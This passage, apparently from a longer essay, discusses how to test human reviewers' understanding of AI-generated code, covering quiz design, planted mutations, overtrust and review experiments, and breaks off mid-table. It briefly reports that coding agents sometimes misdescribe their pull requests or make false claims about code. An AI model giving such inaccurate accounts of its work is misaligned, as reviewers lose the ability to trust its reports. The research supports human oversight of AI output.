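A timed test can mistakenly include the time people spend entering an answer, which can be a large part of the total when the code is short. Feitelson describes an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which participants indicated that they had understood the code, and the software stopped the clock before opening a window for the answer.

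Feitelson also advises against combining time and correctness into one score when code contains something misleading. In an experiment on loops, people took slightly longer over loops that counted down, but made more mistakes with loops that started or ended at an unusual point. The researchers interpreted time as reflecting difficulty and mistakes as reflecting surprise. Similarly, a reader who trusts the name `charge_once` can answer quickly but incorrectly.

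A short reading test without code would show how far reading speed accounts for the scores. In *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information*, Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019) propose a more formal check that uses a separate measure of some other skill. If the test depends on that skill, speed and accuracy should be more closely related in people who are better at it; otherwise, the skill should make no difference to that relationship. They applied this check to an adult reading test. In a code quiz, speed and accuracy should be more closely related in people who are better at tracing programs, but typing speed should have no such effect.

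### Four questions about one function

Here is `charge_once` again, with line numbers:

```text
 1  def charge_once(order_id, card, amount, receipts, bank):
 2      if order_id in receipts:
 3          return receipts[order_id]
 4      try:
 5          receipt = bank.charge(card, amount)
 6      except TimeoutError:
 7          log("bank did not answer", order_id)
 8          return None
 9      receipts[order_id] = receipt
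10      return receipt
```

The table has one example of each of White and colleagues' four kinds of question. In all four questions, the table of receipts starts empty, no other code changes it, and each call finishes before the next starts.

| Kind | Question | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental execution | The program calls the function for order 17, then 17 again, then 18, then 17. The bank times out on the first request only. How many requests does the function send to the bank? | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
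| Summarization | When does the function contact the bank? | At most once for each order; every time the program calls it; in a loop until the bank answers; only if the order has no receipt | Only if the order has no receipt |
| Structure | A programmer deletes line 9. Which line can now never run? | 3, 7, 8, 10 | 3 |
| Maintenance | After a timeout, later calls for that order should return "pending" without contacting the bank. Directly above which line should a programmer add `receipts[order_id] = "pending"`, indented like that line? | 2, 7, 9, 10 | 7 |

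A good wrong answer is one that a person would choose after a particular misreading of the code. In the mental execution question, someone who trusts the function's name will answer 2, one request for each order. Someone who overlooks the table of receipts will answer 4. The wrong answers to the summarization question describe the same two mistakes in words. A reviewer who makes the first mistake in both questions reveals a specific false belief, which is more useful to know than a score of two out of four.

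Each question also serves as a check on the other. Feitelson notes that a person can work out what code prints by following it one instruction at a time, as a computer would, without grasping its purpose. A correct answer to the mental execution question alone is therefore limited evidence of understanding.

Test writers can easily include a supposedly wrong option that is correct. In the maintenance question, adding the new line at line 4 would work. It looks wrong because it would mark every new order as pending before the function contacts the bank. But if the bank answers, line 9 replaces "pending" with the receipt, and if the bank times out, "pending" stays. If the options included both 4 and 7, some people who understood the code very well would choose 4 and lose the mark.

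A much worse question is "What does `charge_once` do?", with the options that it sorts orders by price, charges a card only once for each order however often the program calls the function, deletes old log files, or converts currencies. Anyone can get the mark without reading the code, because the expected answer matches the function's name, is the longest option and is the only one about charging. That answer is also false, because the function can charge a card twice after a timeout, so people who understood the code have no correct option to choose.

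Feitelson found a similar weakness in a real experiment on how well people remembered names in code. The options for one question were `fill_pathname`, `full_mathname`, `full_pathname` and `full_pathnum`. Only `full_pathname` makes sense as a name, so people could pick it without remembering anything.

### Clues in the options and in other questions

Test writers can check for clues to the answer by hiding everything except the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tried this with AI models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions from the options alone. In one question, about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, a Gemini model correctly chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. It no longer got the question right after the researchers replaced the car engine with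 a gas stove.

The models sometimes found the right answer by working out what the question must have been, which takes some knowledge of the subject, so their success does not always mean the question is bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore flags a shortcut only when models find the right answer from the options but fail to guess the question. It also checks questions against 19 rules from education research. For example, a question should have one right answer and plausible wrong ones, and every option should fit the question grammatically. Code quizzes also need a check in which people see the questions and options but not the code. These people would easily answer the bad question about `charge_once` correctly, but they could only guess which line never runs.

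Companies may want AI to write a new quiz for each pull request, but the wrong answer options are a weak point there too. In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) had six experienced programming teachers judge 288 questions that their AI system had written about Python code. The teachers agreed that 98.6% of the questions matched the intended topic, but they approved the wrong options in only 79.9%. In another 15.6%, they rejected wrong options that a second AI model had approved, so an automatic check is not enough. Each teacher judged different questions, so it's unclear how often they would have agreed. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) reports a typical fault in another system, whose wrong options for code questions often changed only one or two variables.

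One question can also reveal the answer to another, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots. The maintenance question in the table implies that the function currently contacts the bank again after a timeout. Someone who had answered 2 to the mental execution question could use this to correct their answer. The maintenance question should therefore come last, on a page from which people can't return to earlier questions.

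### Questions that a summary would answer

Some reviewers will have read an AI-written description instead of the code. An accurate description of `charge_once` might read, "Returns the stored receipt if there is one. Otherwise charges the card and stores the receipt, or returns nothing if the bank times out." This description answers the summarization question, and with a little thought a reviewer can also use it to work out the answer to the mental execution question, which is 3. A reviewer has to read the code to answer the other two questions.

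White and colleagues' students could get such summaries in the three tasks with Gemini, so their scores may have been equal partly because some questions could be answered from a summary.

Reviewers shouldn't necessarily lose marks for learning from a summary. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found that programmers understood code better when they had information about the algorithms in it. The programmers had to simulate code mentally and complete maintenance exercises, so the benefit went beyond repeating a description. However, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes understated their changes or described changes they had not made, although only 1.7% of pull requests had a serious mismatch.

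Most descriptions are broadly accurate, so a test writer will usually have to ask about something the description leaves out. For `charge_once`, the description leaves out the possibility that the bank took the money before the timeout, and none of the four questions in the table covers this.

### Guessing and the length of the test

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Their expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75. A person who scores 55% therefore probably knew about 40% of the answers, since (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. If White and colleagues' questions had four options each, this correction would lower their students' average from about 80% to about 74%.

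This correction assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which isn't always true. Someone who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing right, so the formula gives them too much credit. Someone who trusts the name `charge_once` will consistently choose the wrong answers that fit the name rather than guess. They could score below 25%, and the formula would give a negative number. If everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change their ranking. It is mainly useful for interpreting a score by itself, such as when deciding whether 55% should be a pass.

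Luck matters more in a short test. On four questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer has a 4.7% chance (4 × 0.25³ × 0.75) of getting exactly three right and a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of getting all four right. If the pass mark is three, about 5% of these guessers will pass, as will 31% of people who can rule out two options in every question and guess between the other two.

More questions make a test more reliable, meaning that it scores the same person more consistently. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *n* times as long has reliability *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If four questions had a reliability of 0.4, for example, the test would have to be 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) / (0.4 × (1 − 0.8)) = 6 times as long, or 24 questions, to reach 0.8. At 30 to 45 seconds each, 24 questions would take 12 to 18 minutes, plus the time to read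 the code.

White and colleagues' students each answered 24 questions, but only 12 in each condition. On the same assumption, a student's score in one condition would have a reliability of about 0.67. This matters less for comparing the averages of the two conditions than it would for judging one student, because individual luck tends to even out in an average.

The formula also requires the extra questions to be comparable to the original ones without overlapping with them. If several questions depend on line 2 of `charge_once`, someone who misunderstands that line could lose several marks for one mistake. A writer who tried to get 24 questions out of ten lines would end up repeating some questions and giving away the answers to others. A company that wants to know how well a reviewer reads code in general can spread the questions over several functions. But if it wants to know whether the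 reviewer understood one small pull request, the change may not contain enough to ask about, and a multiple-choice test will then be too unreliable to judge that person.

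## Finding planted changes in self-written, generated and unseen code

A small pull request may not contain enough for a reliable multiple-choice test, but an examiner can plant several faults, called mutations, in almost any piece of code and see which ones a reader finds. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used mutations to compare how well 35 people understood code they had written themselves, code they had produced with a language model and code they had never seen. On average, participants found 88.5% of the mutations in their own code, 80% in the generated code and 66.9% in the unseen code.

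Researchers had rarely tested people on their own code. Programming teachers test students on code they wrote, but Oertel and colleagues found no experiment that did this among the 95 in the mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues.

### One method in each mode

The participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The experiment had three tasks, each requiring one Java method. The first method removes the last line break from a piece of text, the second converts a percentage to a grade, and the third calculates an invoice from the customer type and order size. The third method also depends on code in several other files, which participants had to understand and describe to the assistant.

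Each participant wrote one method alone, produced one with an AI assistant and only read the description of the third. This is a crossover design, like White and colleagues', in which everyone works under every condition. The three tasks could be matched with the three modes in six ways and done in six orders, giving 36 possible arrangements. The researchers randomised the order and balanced the matching so that people with similar experience and skill did not get the same combination of tasks and modes.

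Participants read each description before they knew which mode they would be in, because someone who expected to hand the task to an assistant might have skimmed it. This worked for the first two tasks, but by the third a participant could tell which mode was left.

Participants could run their code and search the web while programming. The experimenter then ran hidden tests on each solution and returned any solution that failed, with an input that gave the wrong result. After the last task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood their solutions.

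The experimenter then planted four mutations in each of the two methods the participant had produced. The unseen method had five, so that participants couldn't stop searching after finding four. Participants saw each method beside its description, in the same order as before, and marked what they thought was wrong. They could no longer run the code or look anything up.

The assistant was a chat window running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that the researchers hosted themselves to protect participants' data. They switched off its step-by-step "thinking" mode to get faster answers. With enough context it could solve all three tasks, but when the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed ten times out of ten. Participants therefore had to do some of the work themselves. A stronger model would have left them less to do, and they might have understood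 less as a result. Oertel and colleagues also mention that understanding might instead improve, because a stronger model would write code closer to what developers expect.

### Five kinds of mutation

Here is a simplified version of the first method. Windows ends a line with two characters, `\r\n`, while most other systems use only `\n`.

```java
String chomp(String text) {
    int end = text.length();
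    if (text.endsWith("\r\n")) {
        end = end - 2;
    } else if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
        end = end - 1;
    }
    return text.substring(0, end);
}
```

A mutation could remove the word `else`:

```java
String chomp(String text) {
    int end = text.length();
    if (text.endsWith("\r\n")) {
        end = end - 2;
    }
    if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
        end = end - 1;
    }
    return text.substring(0, end);
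}
```

The method still turns `cat\n` into `cat`. But text that ends in `\r\n` also ends in `\n`, so the computer now carries out both steps and turns `cat\r\n` into `ca`. A programmer who tests only with `\n` will not notice the error.

Oertel and colleagues used five kinds of mutation, or operators, based on the Java tool MuJava. The examples in the table apply four of them to `chomp` and the fifth to an imaginary invoice method.

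| Operator | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one | A whole number becomes one larger or smaller | `end - 2` becomes `end - 3` |
| Condition | A test becomes its opposite, or "and" becomes "or" | `text.endsWith("\n")` becomes `!text.endsWith("\n")` |
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus, or terms change places | `end - 1` becomes `end + 1` |
| Enumeration value | One value from a fixed list replaces another | `Customer.PRIVATE` becomes `Customer.BUSINESS` |
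| Control flow | The order or choice of steps changes | `else if` becomes `if` |

The mutated code always compiled, so nobody could find a mutation just by spotting broken Java.

This kind of test is easy to score because the experimenter knows where every mutation is, so graders don't have to agree on the quality of an explanation. The task is also the same for self-written, generated and unseen code, whereas a recall test wouldn't work for unseen code. But unlike most reviewers, participants know that the code contains faults.

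### A test that nobody expected

The researchers first told participants that the study was about how generative AI affects code quality and efficiency, and how developers work with it. This was true, but they didn't mention the comprehension test until the programming was over, because they thought people who knew about it would study their code unusually closely.

Their reason comes from memory research. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had people copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed the original or the copy, but never both at once. People could memorise several pictures at a time or keep looking back. In the first of three experiments, each with 172 people, half had to wait two seconds whenever they looked back. They looked back less often and copied less efficiently, but remembered more in a surprise test. In the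 third experiment, people who had to look back as much as possible but knew about the memory test almost completely made up for the harm to their memory. Knowing about the test didn't help as much in the second experiment, where people could choose how often to look back and those who did so more still remembered less.

A surprise test probably measures what developers learn when they are only trying to get code to work, which is close to their usual situation, while an announced test measures what they can learn when they have a reason to. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study knew a quiz would follow, and those who used an assistant still scored lower, so the harm doesn't seem to depend on the test being a surprise.

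People can't fully consent to a test they don't know about, so Oertel and colleagues told participants enough at the start to let them refuse, for example if they disliked using language models, and explained the real purpose at the end. They also asked participants not to tell anyone else, but participants who know one another, as students on the same course often do, may talk anyway. Grinschgl and colleagues had to replace the data of 14 people in their first experiment who had known about the surprise test.

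A company could surprise its reviewers with a test only once. After that, they would read code knowing a test might follow, so their scores would no longer show how they read when they don't expect one. The company might still be happy with this if it made them read more carefully.

### Faster and more complete in their own code

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
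| Average time on the method | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average seconds per mutation found | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| The same, estimated by the statistical model | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Wrong marks, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues report that participants were 20% faster and found 11% more mutations in code they had written themselves than in generated code. The 11% is a relative difference. Participants found 124 of 140 mutations in their own code and 112 of 140 in the generated code, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra mutation for every three people.

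The researchers did not test either figure for statistical significance. They tested seconds per mutation, which combines the two, in a model that allowed for differences between people, tasks and orders. Participants needed 21.7% less time per mutation in their own code than in generated code (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the difference could be negligible or quite large. They needed 52.3% less time per mutation in generated code than in unseen code, a much clearer difference (p < 0.001). All three pairwise differences between the modes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

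According to the model, people took about 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in their own. One sentence in the paper reverses this, saying that they took "268% longer" in their own code.

Seconds per mutation is a risky measure for judging individuals. Someone who finds two obvious mutations in 40 seconds and stops scores 20 seconds per mutation, which is better than the 30 seconds scored by someone who finds all four in two minutes. For people who found none, the researchers used the total time, so someone who gave up after 30 seconds would also score 30. This doesn't undermine the overall comparison, because participants were both faster and more successful in their own code. But if the purpose is to stop faults from reaching customers, the share of mutations found matters more than speed.

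The unseen condition is closest to reviewing a pull request from a coding agent. The participants had read the description carefully and knew the code contained faults, yet they missed a third of the faults, and one in eight of their marks was wrong. The extra mutation makes the comparison with the other conditions slightly uneven, as Oertel and colleagues acknowledge, but it can hardly explain a gap this large.

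People did considerably better on methods they had produced with the assistant than on unseen ones, so prompting it and checking its output must have taught them something. The gap can't be due to AI-written code being harder to read, because a language model also wrote the unseen methods for two of the three tasks. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand, but gave as an example an unseen method that a language model had written.

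Participants needed 14 and a half minutes on average with the assistant and almost 25 without it, a significant difference. With it, they took only half a minute longer to search for mutations. Oertel and colleagues describe the lost understanding as a small debt that participants promptly repaid. That description is reasonable for the extra half minute, but in real software the 12 additional mutations they missed could each have taken up far more than the ten minutes saved.

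### Copying the description and pasting the code

Comprehension in the generated mode also depended on how people used the assistant. The researchers measured reliance as the share of lines in the final method that also appeared in the assistant's answers. They treated copying more of the task description into prompts as a sign of low engagement. Participants who relied more on the assistant or copied more of the description took longer to find each mutation, and doing both was associated with a further slowdown, with all three effects significant.

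Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it used one generated method from each of 35 people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the same caution applies here as to Shen and Tamkin's trial. People who rated themselves as better at using language models also took longer per mutation. They may have been more practised at getting working code without reading it, but this is a guess.

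Participants do not seem to have spent the time they saved on checking the result. The screen recordings show no obvious difference between the modes in how much they tested their code or reread the description. Ten of the 33 participants with usable interviews said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were moderately informative. They gave them before they knew they would search for mutations, so their results couldn't influence the ratings. Each extra point was associated with 19.6% less time per mutation (p = 0.041). But 18 of the 33 participants gave their own code and the generated code the same rating, 12 rated their own higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher. Most ratings were 4 or 5, which makes it hard to distinguish between participants. Nearly all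 of these developers would have said they understood their generated code, but they missed a fifth of the mutations.

### Remembering the original

The most serious doubt about the experiment is that an author can find a mutation by remembering the original code. Someone who remembers typing `else if` can mark a bare `if` as the mutation without knowing how the code handles `cat\r\n`.

When Oertel and colleagues asked participants about this after the search, they said they had remembered, on average, 59.3% of the mutations they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in generated code. Roughly, memory would then account for about 74 of the 124 mutations found in self-written code and 38 of the 112 found in generated code. Excluding those, participants found about 50 of the remaining 66 mutations in their own code (76%) and 74 of the remaining 102 in generated code (72%).

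Memory could therefore explain most of the difference in the number of mutations found. The calculation can't prove this, because people may not know how they noticed something, and they might have worked out many of the remembered mutations anyway. It also doesn't cover speed. Some of the benefit of writing the code does seem to come from understanding, since five participants said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming.

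The researchers accept that they may have measured recall. They reply that people who said they understood their code better also found mutations faster, and that a developer who has to fix something uses memory as well as comprehension. The first reply is weak because people who remember their code well will probably also say they understand it. The second is right about a developer who returns to a method an hour later, but less convincing for one who returns after six months, or for a reviewer, who has nothing to remember.

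Research on proofreading gives some reason to distinguish remembering a text's surface form from understanding it. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes contradictory findings on whether people find more errors in a familiar text. In one line of research, people noticed more misspellings in a passage they had previously typed, but not in one they had used as a source for their own essay. Typing out a method could similarly help someone spot a changed character without helping them understand the method.

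Researchers could reduce the role of memory in a future experiment by waiting a few weeks, or by renaming the variables and changing the layout, before planting anything. They could also add harmless changes, such as replacing `end - 1` with `-1 + end`. A person who relies on memory will mark these too, while one who understands the code will leave them alone. Asking for an input that makes the method fail would test understanding more directly, but it would take longer and some answers would be harder to score.

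People can remember much of a single method, but nobody remembers every line of a large system, so with larger systems memory would probably help less and understanding how the parts interact would matter more. Oertel and colleagues think that the loss of understanding is less pronounced in small tasks and call for experiments with larger systems. Three participants who had noticed little or no difference in these small tasks also expected the difference to grow with task size. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against it.

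The experimenter planted the mutations by hand during the session and could know which method the participant had written alone. An experimenter could unintentionally plant slightly easier mutations in one mode. The researchers reduced this risk by trying to plant similar mutations in similar solutions, but a program that chose the places at random would be safer.

### Planted faults and the faults AI systems make

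A person can find every planted change in a function and still miss a flaw in the original code. In the payment function `charge_once`, a careful reader would notice if an examiner changed `in` to `not in`. But the function can also charge twice after a timeout because of something the original code leaves out. An author who overlooked this omission while writing the function could remember every line perfectly, find all four planted changes and still approve the function.

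AI systems seem to make this kind of mistake often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes an analysis of 333 bugs in Python code from older code generators. The most common were misinterpretations of the task and missing corner cases, which developers also considered the hardest to find and fix. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the statements that coding agents make as they work. About one in nine of the false statements referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a function. Most were about how real parts of the code behave, and a reader has to trace the code to notice them.

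Changing a single operator can't imitate all of this. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) tried to recreate real bugs by combining mutations and could not do so reliably, mainly because common mutation operators don't add new method calls or blocks of code. Mutations still have some value as substitutes. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) summarises research in which automated tests that catch more mutations also tend to catch more real faults, although about 27% of real faults had no such link with the usual mutations. But these tests run the code, and a fault that they catch easily may be hard for a person to see.

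The most direct comparison of real and planted errors in code review used AI models as the reviewers. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models descriptions of 42 hardware designs, together with code that contained either a real error by a language model or a single mutation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutations (1.8%), a statistically significant difference. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutation changes one visible symbol, while a language model's error sits in code that looks right throughout. People may well miss more real errors than mutations too, but results from models can't establish that.

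An older experiment with human reviewers points in the opposite direction. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to review short answers from ChatGPT. Reviewers found planted bugs harder to catch than ChatGPT's own. But the people who planted the bugs were told to make them subtle enough to get past an AI reviewer at least some of the time, and a person had already caught all of ChatGPT's own bugs used in the comparison. The result therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI's researchers chose the bugs, though it does show that planted bugs are not always easy to catch.

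Examiners can also ask a language model to plant more realistic faults. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people who knew Python tried to tell such faults from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The planted faults looked real, but they may still have been easier or harder to find than real ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used a language model to create faults that spread over several lines, because the usual operators don't produce them.

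The best faults for testing whether someone can oversee AI-written code are probably errors that AI systems have actually made, in code for which a corrected version exists. The corrected version lets the examiner score answers as easily as with mutations. But such a collection can include only errors that somebody has already noticed, which is also a weakness of ChatGPT's natural bugs in McAleese and colleagues' experiment.

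## Judging whether generated code is correct, and the effect of overtrust

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed beginning students functions written by a language model and asked what each would return for three inputs. Half of the functions contained mistakes the model had made. The students got all three answers right in 52 of 160 attempts (32.5%). Nearly every student at least once gave the result the function should have returned instead of what it did return. Zi and colleagues suspect overtrust, which means accepting output more readily than its accuracy warrants. Researchers call this automation bias when the output comes from a machine.

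### Reading the description, then the code

The 32 students had all completed one introductory Python course. They each worked on five problems, with functions written by Code Llama, one of the stronger public coding models in mid-2024. Each problem had eight versions of the function, one for each combination of correct or faulty, with or without comments, and with or without loops and similar constructs.

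In the first part of each task, students read a description in English and predicted what a function matching it should return for three inputs. In the second part, they saw the code and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. They passed a part only if all three predictions were right, so a student who got 69% of predictions right would pass only about a third of the parts, if the predictions were independent.

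The two parts help show where students got stuck. Students passed the description part in 95 of the 160 attempts but failed the code part in 55 of those 95. Misunderstanding the problem can't easily explain those 55 failures. In the 65 attempts where students failed the description part, they passed the code part only 12 times.

Here is a simplified version of one faulty function, which should reverse every word in a list and then sort the list:

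```python
def reverse_words(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    return [word[::-1] for word in words]
```

Given `["raw", "live"]`, the function should return `["evil", "war"]`. But the last line reverses the words a second time, so the function returns `["live", "raw"]`. A student who predicts `["evil", "war"]` in the second part has repeated the answer from the description. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, although the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. Only three said they had assumed that the code worked.

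Unfamiliarity with Python is another possible explanation, besides trust. Eighteen students said that the code used Python features they didn't know, and one had never seen anything like `[::-1]`. A student who can't read that expression may rely on the description as the best available guess, without trusting the model. Sixteen students also reported that they noticed a function was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. They failed those items, but a reviewer who noticed the same thing would be right to reject the change.

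The correct functions have the opposite weakness. Their descriptions and code lead to the same answers, so a student could pass the second part without reading the code. This is probably part of the reason students did significantly better on correct functions. Zi and colleagues also had no human-written functions for comparison, so the experiment can't show that students would have trusted a person's code less.

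### Plausible checks and plausible comments

More experienced programmers also have trouble recognising faulty output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers with a wide range of experience. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. Some researchers hope AI systems can write assertions about what a function should do, so that a reviewer can check one short line instead of the whole function.

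A model might propose this assertion to run after every call to the payment function `charge_once`:

```python
assert order_id in receipts
```

It fits the function's name, but it would wrongly stop the program after every timeout, when the function stores no receipt.

Each programmer judged ten assertions that language models had written about short functions. The researchers told them to assume that the functions were correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

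Some of the assertions came with a comment, also written by a model. The researchers had classified each comment as an exact match for its assertion, stricter, looser or wrong. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. With a poor comment, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times the odds with an exact one (p = 0.037). Programmers were also more confident with a poor comment than with no comment, at 4.25 against 3.99 (p = 0.005). The accuracy result compares poor comments with exact ones, so it doesn't establish that a poor comment is worse for accuracy than no comment.

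Ten developers thought aloud while doing similar tasks, and they often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase. This can fail when every phrase seems to have a counterpart. Kaufman and Murali give the example of an assertion about whether any two numbers in a list are close together. One condition is meant to prevent comparing a number with itself, but it also skips pairs of equal numbers, which should count as close.

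Explanations can also mislead people in tasks other than programming. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. When the answers included explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers.

### Review notes from an AI system

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, examined how starting from an AI system's notes affects reviewers. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including some bugs but mostly weaknesses such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed programs without notes, with notes from ChatGPT, or with notes that covered every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete notes themselves and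 asked ChatGPT to rephrase them, but told participants that the notes were generated automatically.

Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those given ChatGPT's notes also found a median of 50%, but the notes already contained 42% of the problems on average, so these reviewers added very little. They mostly commented on the lines that the notes mentioned, while developers without notes spread their comments more widely. One bug missing from the notes made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

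Reviewers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised. Many of these were real but unimportant, so the high rate doesn't necessarily show overtrust. Two outside developers gave them an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. When reviewers had the complete notes, they usually reported every planted problem but saved no time, which suggests that they checked the notes before accepting them. The researchers didn't plant any false notes, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would have accepted one.

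### Labels that name AI

If reviewers trust or distrust code because a machine wrote it, labeling the code as AI-assisted should change how they judge it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomized whether the description said that AI had helped and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

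The sentence about the author's use of AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or its author. For the author's competence, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.13 standard deviations lower to 0.06 higher. The engineers did judge code partly by its supposed author, rating it about 0.15 standard deviations lower when that author was junior.

Earlier studies had found that people were rated lower for using AI. Butler and colleagues describe one at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the effect was noticeable only among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, so familiarity may explain the different result. Some of them may also have overlooked the label. The researchers did not ask whether they had noticed it, though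 engineers who left written feedback mentioned AI more often when the label was present (28 of 238 reviews against 7 of 236).

The experiment recorded ratings and counted comments, but did not score which bugs the engineers found. Engineers who gave faulty code the same rating under both labels may have read it equally well or equally badly. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

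Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults. They labelled each segment as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants but not for others.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the most complex segment. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues took to mean that they read no more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they read labelled code more carefully. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which was included in the labels and which 14 participants said they used. The study did not measure how well participants found faults, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

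### Maintainers who turn down accepted code

Ordinary changes have no planted faults to check a reviewer's answers against, and there is reason to be careful about using an experienced reviewer's verdict as the standard instead. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches written by AI systems and 47 written by people. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. They did not know where any patch came from, and they approved only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all 47 and all had passed the automated tests.

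The maintainers did not necessarily misjudge the other 32%. A maintainer can ask for changes because of style, and on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable. The issues were old, the projects' usual automated checks weren't available, and the maintainers earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to be strict. The human patches could also contain faults that nobody noticed when they were accepted. With only 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from roughly 54% to 80%.

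METR wanted to know how often AI patches that pass automated tests would satisfy a maintainer. It divided the maintainers' approval rate for a model's patches by the 68% for human patches, so it would report a 34% approval rate as 50%. This is a sensible way to compare AI patches with human ones, but it gives the share of AI patches that are good enough only if maintainers approve 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also approved 20% of bad patches (an invented figure), and *g* is the share of good patches, then 0.68*g* + 0.20(1 − *g*) = 0.34, so *g* is about 29% rather than 50%.

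METR has a little evidence that maintainers rarely approve bad patches. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, maintainers may be more likely to miss the faults that the tests miss.

A company that marked its reviewers against a maintainer's verdict would therefore penalise some of them for approving code that a project had accepted. It would do better to ask reviewers both whether the change does what it should and whether they would merge it, and to require a reason for each rejection. METR asked for reasons, and distinguished code that didn't work or broke other code from code that was badly written. An objection to style is legitimate, but it is poor evidence that the reviewer understood what the code does.

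### Telling faulty code from correct code

Even with a perfect answer key, the percentage of correct decisions depends on both how well a reviewer can tell correct changes from faulty ones and how willing the reviewer is to accept changes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two separately. Aiersilan (2026), in *The Vibe-Check Protocol*, proposes using it to test whether students notice errors in generated code, but has not yet collected any data.

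The theory assumes that each change gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Correct changes tend to give better impressions than faulty ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The reviewer accepts every change whose impression is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

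*d′* = *z*(share of correct changes accepted) − *z*(share of faulty changes accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is about 1.28. A reviewer who can't tell correct changes from faulty ones has a *d′* of 0. The position of the threshold, *c*, is minus the average of the two *z* values, so it is negative for a reviewer who leans towards accepting and positive for one who leans towards rejecting.

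The table compares two reviewers, using invented numbers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
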